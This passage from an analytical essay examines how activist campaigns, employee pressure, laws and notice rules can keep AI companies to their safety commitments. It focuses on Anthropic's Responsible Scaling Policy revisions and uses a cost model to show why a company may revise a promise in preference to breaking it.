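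"A quarter" is also a generous estimate for an ordinary campaign, because prominent boycotts have already attracted attention, which most boycotts never do. A concession can also be much smaller than the original demand. Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement is easy, so it is weak evidence that a boycott could delay a product.

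### Copying the method in AI safety

Some members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded work on both farm animals and AI safety, want AI campaigners to copy these methods. They argue that pressure on companies has worked for several causes. AI safety has expert groups that advise companies and governments, and volunteers who demonstrate for a halt to AI development. But they say it lacks the kind of professional group that applied this pressure, one that pursues a few companies for years over precise demands while friendlier groups help those companies comply. They suggest that experienced animal campaigners could train its staff.

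Compliance with a cage-free egg pledge is easy to see, because a company either buys caged eggs or it doesn't, and its suppliers know which. Some AI commitments are nearly as simple, such as including risk tiers in a safety report, but campaigners could not check in the same way whether a company guards its model weights. The Better Chicken Commitment illustrates the difficulty with pledges that have many parts: 76% of the companies that had promised to meet it by 2025 had not publicly reported any progress. Faunalytics estimates that meeting the commitment raises production costs by 6% to 22%, not very different from the 8% to 19% or more for cage-free eggs, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 6% and 64%. The chicken pledge is also newer and has received less attention from campaigners. A safety framework has many tests and conditions, so it looks more like the chicken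 pledge than the egg pledge.

A more serious difference is how much a company gives up by conceding. A food company can calculate what cage-free eggs will cost, and the figure is small and limited. An AI company that delays a model might lose its lead, and nobody can say in advance what that lead is worth. Supporters of campaigns reply that a race also makes disruption more damaging, since a protest that distracts a company for a month helps its rivals. That is true of campaigns that slow the company down, but a petition or a small demonstration won't. The egg campaigns remain a good model for demands that require little of a company, such as publishing a report on time.

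Egg campaigners also had thousands of target companies, so they could lose many campaigns and still use the companies they won over to embarrass competitors. Ahold Delhaize, for example, had trouble blaming the market when Costco and Trader Joe's had already switched. There are only a few frontier AI companies, which makes them all easy to watch, but if they all refuse a demand, campaigners can't point to a competitor that has agreed to it.

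The egg campaigns also worked partly because they targeted restaurants and supermarkets, which sell to the public under a familiar name and can tell their suppliers what to do. Campaigners rarely needed to persuade egg farmers. The equivalent target for AI would be a large business that buys access to a model, or a cloud company that supplies the computing power. Pressing a bank or a university to require the promised tests in its contract might achieve more than protesting outside OpenAI. The cloud companies are less promising targets because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so they would share in the cost of any delay.

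People who recommend campaigns tend to cite the ones that worked. The fossil fuel industry has faced decades of protests and bad publicity and still sells enormous amounts of oil, probably because the sales are worth more to it than a better image. Safety commitments that would delay a major model may be closer to this case than to the egg campaigns.

### Google's safety report and the hunger strikes

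Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, without a report on its safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In June the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter that PauseAI organised. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Among other things, they asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say when it would publish its safety evaluations. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

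The protest cannot have caused Google to publish the missing report, which had already been out for two months. It may have influenced the launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when Google published a model card straight away. The campaigners wanted this, and it was easy for Google to do. But by then Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, and California had passed SB 53, which requires such reports. The protest, the Code or the law could explain the change. The dispute over Deep Think three months after the launch showed that the campaign had not settled what counts as a new model.

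The hunger strikes of September 2025 had much bigger aims. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, wanted the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's in London, asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would halt development of frontier models if the other major companies did too. Both strikes ended without an agreement. Google did not make the promise Trazzi wanted, which seems a small concession because it would have bound the company only if all its main rivals stopped. Five months later Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, which suggests that the strikes had not persuaded it.

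The protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to enforce an existing commitment, while neither strike did. Campaigns to enforce commitments seem more likely to succeed than others, because the company has already accepted the demand in principle and campaigners can quote its own words. There have been few so far. The largest consumer campaign, the ChatGPT boycott of 2026, was about a military contract.

### What employees can threaten

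AI companies find it much harder to replace a leading researcher than a customer. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, so losing two or three of them might cost a company as much as it gains by skipping the tests in the invented example. Employees also often know about a violation before anyone outside does, and they can act without waiting for an attorney general.

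OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days. But they used that power against a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, at a time when a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt.

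Staff own shares in most of these companies, which makes them a weaker source of pressure. An employee with $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if she starts a scandal that lowers the company's value by 1%, and may lose far more if she has to leave before she can sell. Some employees will still speak out, and those who have already sold their shares can better afford to. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could therefore make its staff more independent by letting them sell, though until they do, the daily share price would remind them how much money they could lose in a scandal.

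In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Within days, OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. This is one of the clearest concessions in the field because the complaint was specific, the company did what its critics wanted, and no other event explains the timing. OpenAI gave up little by conceding, and the change made later violations more likely to become public.

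The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a letter that followed in June, signed by thirteen people, most of them from OpenAI. They said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, and they wanted companies to accept criticism and let staff anonymously report risks to outsiders. SB 53 later gave some employees legal protection, but by then many other people had asked for the same thing.

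Employees have been more active over military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in February 2025. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that in 2026 nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. OpenAI still took its military contract. Within days it added limits on domestic surveillance to the contract, but by then customers were also deleting ChatGPT, so the employees can claim only part of the credit.

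### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest employee letter on safety appeared on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

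Although many employees signed the letter, it was closer to joint lobbying than to a campaign against an employer, because their employers largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it hopes to contribute to the work alongside other labs, with the government leading. The signatories did not ask any company to keep a particular promise, and did not threaten any action if the government refused.

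It did address the reason companies give for breaking expensive promises, which is that their rivals would not wait. A letter that led the government to slow every company down together might do more for safety commitments than one demanding that OpenAI run a certain test.

OpenAI's pause in training that summer is poor evidence that the letter worked. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman attributed a pause to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter. He also said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The incident could have prompted the pause, his remark and many of the signatures. The employees had requested different tools from the internal controls and audits in September's White House accord.

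### When the critics leave

Resigning in protest harms the company once, and then the company no longer has to listen to that person. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, even though they would have complained loudest if they had stayed.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His resignation drew extensive and embarrassing news coverage. OpenAI soon set up a new safety committee of its board, but it also dissolved his team, so nobody was left there to demand the computing power. Leike joined Anthropic, so a competitor gained from OpenAI's loss. If enough researchers moved to companies that kept their safety commitments, breaking one would seriously hurt a company.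 But in 2026 a researcher would have trouble finding a company that had never weakened any of its commitments.

Threatening to resign avoids much of this problem, because the critics stay if the company gives in. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used such a threat to get Sam Altman reinstated as CEO within days, without having to leave. A few dozen researchers could make a similar threat by agreeing in advance to resign together if their company released a model without the safety tests it had promised. The company would know the consequences before it decided, and no employee would have to act alone. This would be much harder to organise than the 2023 letter, because employees would be risking the value of their shares, which the letter helped protect.

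## Weakening a commitment instead of breaking it

If breaking a safety promise becomes riskier, a company may promise less and still release an untested model. Researchers who have agreed to resign over a skipped test have no reason to leave if their company has already stopped promising to run it. An attorney general can enforce a safety framework, but the company that must follow the framework also writes it and can weaken it.

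### Comply, break or revise

In the example of the $200 million delay, the company could keep its promise at a cost of g or break it at an expected cost of p × S. Suppose it could also rewrite the promise so that it no longer requires the tests, at a cost of R. R is the value of the customers, researchers and political goodwill that the company loses when people read the new version, and no court imposes it.

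The company chooses the cheapest option, so it keeps its promise only if g exceeds neither p × S nor R. Suppose R is $100 million and the fine is still $1.5 billion.

| Probability of a sanction | Comply | Break | Revise | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | $200 million | $56 million | $100 million | Break |
| 0.075 | $200 million | $113 million | $100 million | Revise |
| 0.1715 | $200 million | $257 million | $100 million | Revise |
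| 1 | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $100 million | Revise |

The company switches from breaking its promise to revising it when p passes 100 / 1,500, or about 0.067. If outsiders noticed every violation, p would rise to 0.075, which is enough to cause the switch, and raising p further would have no effect. When the company had only two choices, a p of about 0.17 was enough to deter it. That p still deters the company from breaking its promise, but the company now revises the promise instead and releases the model on the same day it would have by breaking it.

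Revising is even more attractive when a promise would delay several models. If it would delay four, keeping it would cost $800 million and breaking it all four times would cost an average of $225 million in total, but the company may have to pay the $100 million for revising only once. In that case, it would revise even under the original weak enforcement.

When a company revises a commitment openly, the public at least learns that nobody is running the tests. But SB 53, which makes companies follow their own frameworks, mostly raises the penalty for breaking a promise and does much less to raise R.

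### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, once a model gained a certain dangerous ability, the company needed stronger safeguards before it could continue. The original text, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic told the public that it would not train or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

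Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this exception through the policy's footnotes. The first version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

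Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved several of its old promises into the second group.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Pause training and deployment | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
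| Protection against theft by governments | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI development | Recommended for the industry |
| A model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must show in writing that it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public list of goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
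| Overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

In the first of the two situations, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay its own work until it could make an equally strong case.

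Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. For example, the research group RAND says its own strictest security standard is "currently not possible".

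The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The company's board approved the change unanimously.

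Nothing suggests that Anthropic acted out of fear of a fine. The policy was voluntary, and SB 53 didn't cover it. The case therefore doesn't prove that more certain punishment leads to weaker promises. But Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, explained itself in public and kept growing, so R may not be very large.

### Was it better to be honest?

Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". If it arose, the old escape clause would have covered it. Critics could reasonably ask why Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to.

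In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also report that some people have lost trust in the company. Anthropic had let them believe the promise was binding despite the escape clause. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft of the policy, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to believe it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

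Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. If Anthropic instead admits in a report that the risk is too high and goes ahead anyway, it won't face the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

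However, they prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. In their view, if Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise until it became inconvenient and then used the escape clause, this would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little to the risk.

The strongest argument in this defence is that weaker commitments make it easier for companies to be honest. A company that has to pause when a model crosses a threshold has an incentive to conclude that none has. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and its new policy made this much easier to admit. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required protection against theft by governments, which might have meant a long pause. But METR's estimate or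 the discipline of a securities filing may have prompted the admission instead.

The defence is weaker as an argument for dropping the pause altogether. Williams and Freund themselves suggest firm promises that Anthropic could have kept, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also have promised a pause with a time limit.

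Later events suggest that Anthropic could have managed a delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. No incident had forced it to. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

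A company can evidently be cautious without having promised to be. But if Anthropic had decided in November to skip the delay, nobody outside the company could have accused it of breaking its word.

### Four more versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next four and a half months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it; clarifies the threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
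| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the threshold for AI-accelerated progress; limits who must receive full risk reports; requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts them |

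These changes go in different directions. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review, and Anthropic made the changes in 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear wording, so publishing the text did some good. Version 3.4 is more mixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic made this change because it had grown and wanted to protect very sensitive information, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

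In the same version, Anthropic decided that the threshold for AI-accelerated progress is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It said the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define. An outsider might suspect Anthropic of changing the threshold because its models were about to meet it. If so, the change did not work, because Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the threshold.

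The goals on the public list aren't binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic had said it was moderately confident of success when it set the goal, so success wasn't assured. But it could pursue this goal without holding back a product.

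### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies wrote escape clauses too. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said more loosely that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

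OpenAI's conditions are stricter as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The same 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the framework tracks, and that change did not depend on any action by a rival.

Clauses like these reflect a real problem, because a delay sets a company back more when its competitors do not wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

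Suppose keeping a promise costs each company $50 million if its rivals keep similar promises and $200 million if they don't. Revising it costs $100 million, and enforcement is strong enough that nobody wants to break a promise outright. Each company then keeps its promise as long as the others do. But if one revises, keeping the promise becomes more expensive for the rest, and they may all revise in turn. Williams and Freund's worry about imitation is therefore serious, especially because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

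Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a harder version of the problem, a prisoner's dilemma. Getting ahead while everyone else waits is so valuable that each company abandons its promise whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone waited. Reassuring companies about their rivals then doesn't help, and someone has to impose the rule.

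Many people in the industry seem to think they are closer to the second situation. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI argued in June that governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This view may be right, even though it is convenient for a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise.

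Competition can also strengthen commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that weakens a promise loses recruits, which raises R. But the effect depends on some rival still offering the stronger promise.

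### A legal minimum

The most direct remedy is a law that sets a minimum companies cannot revise. Suppose the promised tests take 100 days, at $2 million a day, and the law requires 60 of those days. Dropping the other 40 would save the company only $80 million, so if revising the commitment still costs $100 million, the company will keep its whole promise. That assumption is favourable, because a smaller cut might cause less outrage and so cost the company less. The fine for breaking the law must also be large enough to deter the company from skipping all the tests.

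Existing law does little to limit how dangerous a model may be. Neither SB 53 nor New York's act sets such a limit. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it requires a company to reduce systemic risk regardless of the commitments in its safety framework, but signatories of the Code of Practice still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The White House accord's minimum standards are voluntary and concern internal controls.

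Companies can try to keep a legal minimum low while legislators are writing it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic agreed to revise it, including that part. Lotz quotes Amodei's later view that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". In states that already had stronger laws, a weak federal law that blocked them would be worse than no federal law.

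Once a minimum exists, a company can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this "creative compliance" in their research on British company accounts. British law required companies to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts, and defined a subsidiary largely by who owned more than half of its shares. Companies legally kept debts out of their accounts by setting up businesses that they controlled but that fell just outside this definition, and putting the debts there.

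AI companies can weaken a commitment in many ways without breaking it. If the law requires a test for loss of control, a company can choose an easy one. If a rule applies when a company "deploys" a model, it can call the release a preview or an experiment. xAI similarly argued that its lying threshold did not cover a coding model. In February, Anthropic considered defining the safeguards for its most capable future models in a way that made compliance easy, which was possible because it had never fully defined them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its policy.

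British accounting regulators responded in the 1990s with a broader rule that accounts had to reflect the substance of a transaction, not just its legal form. An AI law could similarly require tests that a competent outsider would consider adequate. But violations of a broad rule are harder to prove, because experts can disagree about what is adequate. McBarnet and Whelan also warned that companies press regulators for detailed guidance on a broad rule and then exploit the details. A law probably needs both a list of tests that anyone can check and a general duty that covers attempts to get around the list.

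### Notice and reasons

Rules can also require a company to announce and justify a change, and several already do. If a company materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A signatory of the EU Code must give the AI Office its updated framework within five business days of confirming it, and describe how and why the framework changed. Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

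Disclosing a change thirty days after making it is too late for anyone to stop it. A company could arguably weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. A company can also hide an important change among many others. Anthropic (2026) lists marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, though it did explain the main changes in 3.0 clearly.

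Notice works by increasing R, so it works only if people object. It might help to require a company to list every promise it has removed or weakened, next to the old wording, before the change takes effect. A customer or journalist could then see in five minutes the changes that Williams and Freund needed a long article to explain. But making open revisions more embarrassing also gives companies a reason to leave the text alone and quietly reinterpret it, so someone would also need to check what the company does.

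### A delay before a weaker rule

None of these rules makes a company wait before a weaker promise takes effect. In the example, each day of waiting costs $2 million, so a 50-day wait would raise the cost of revising from $100 million to $200 million. Keeping the promise also costs $200 million, so the company would gain nothing by revising. Even if nobody objected to the change, a 100-day wait would remove the gain, because the company could run the tests in that time.

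A company could get around this by revising early. Anthropic says it changed its policy before it reached the levels where the old promise would have been most burdensome, so a wait of 50 or 100 days might have made no difference. A better rule would keep the old promise in force for every model whose training had already begun. Privacy law offers a rough precedent. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. The commission treated applying the new policy to old data as an unfair practice. Under a similar rule, an AI company could still weaken its promise for models it had not started training, but it would have to decide many months before it knew how dangerous they were or how close its rivals would be.

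A delay can also keep a bad rule in force. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. Anthropic may well have been right, even though changing a deadline after missing it looks suspicious. Someone has to decide whether such a change weakens the commitment, and at Anthropic the board does so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A trust or outside evaluator with the power to waive the delay would be more credible than the board, provided the company could not easily replace it.

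### Promises conditional on others

The last remedy is to make each company's promise depend on its rivals' promises. Such a promise would be easier to keep because no company would have to wait alone. Anthropic's two conditions for delaying are the clearest existing example, and they show how easily such a promise can end up having no effect.

The first condition requires that no rival will soon have a comparable model, which is unlikely to be common if the leading companies are only a few months apart. The second requires strong safeguards at every competitor with such a model. If there are four such competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41%. Neither condition requires any delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is probably also when the danger is greatest.

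Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' safeguards, and it admits it will often lack the information to do so. A company that wants to go ahead can say the evidence isn't strong enough. An outside evaluator could make this excuse harder to use. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other had run a listed test, without revealing how. Anthropic, OpenAI and every other company close to the frontier would have to agree to this. They would also need legal advice, since competitors who agree to hold back products can face antitrust claims.

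Even a verified agreement needs a penalty for leaving it. If Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma describes the situation correctly, each company would sign, wait for the others to slow down, and then find a reason to withdraw. A law imposing the same waiting period on all of them would avoid this, which is a large part of the case for proposals to slow every company together.
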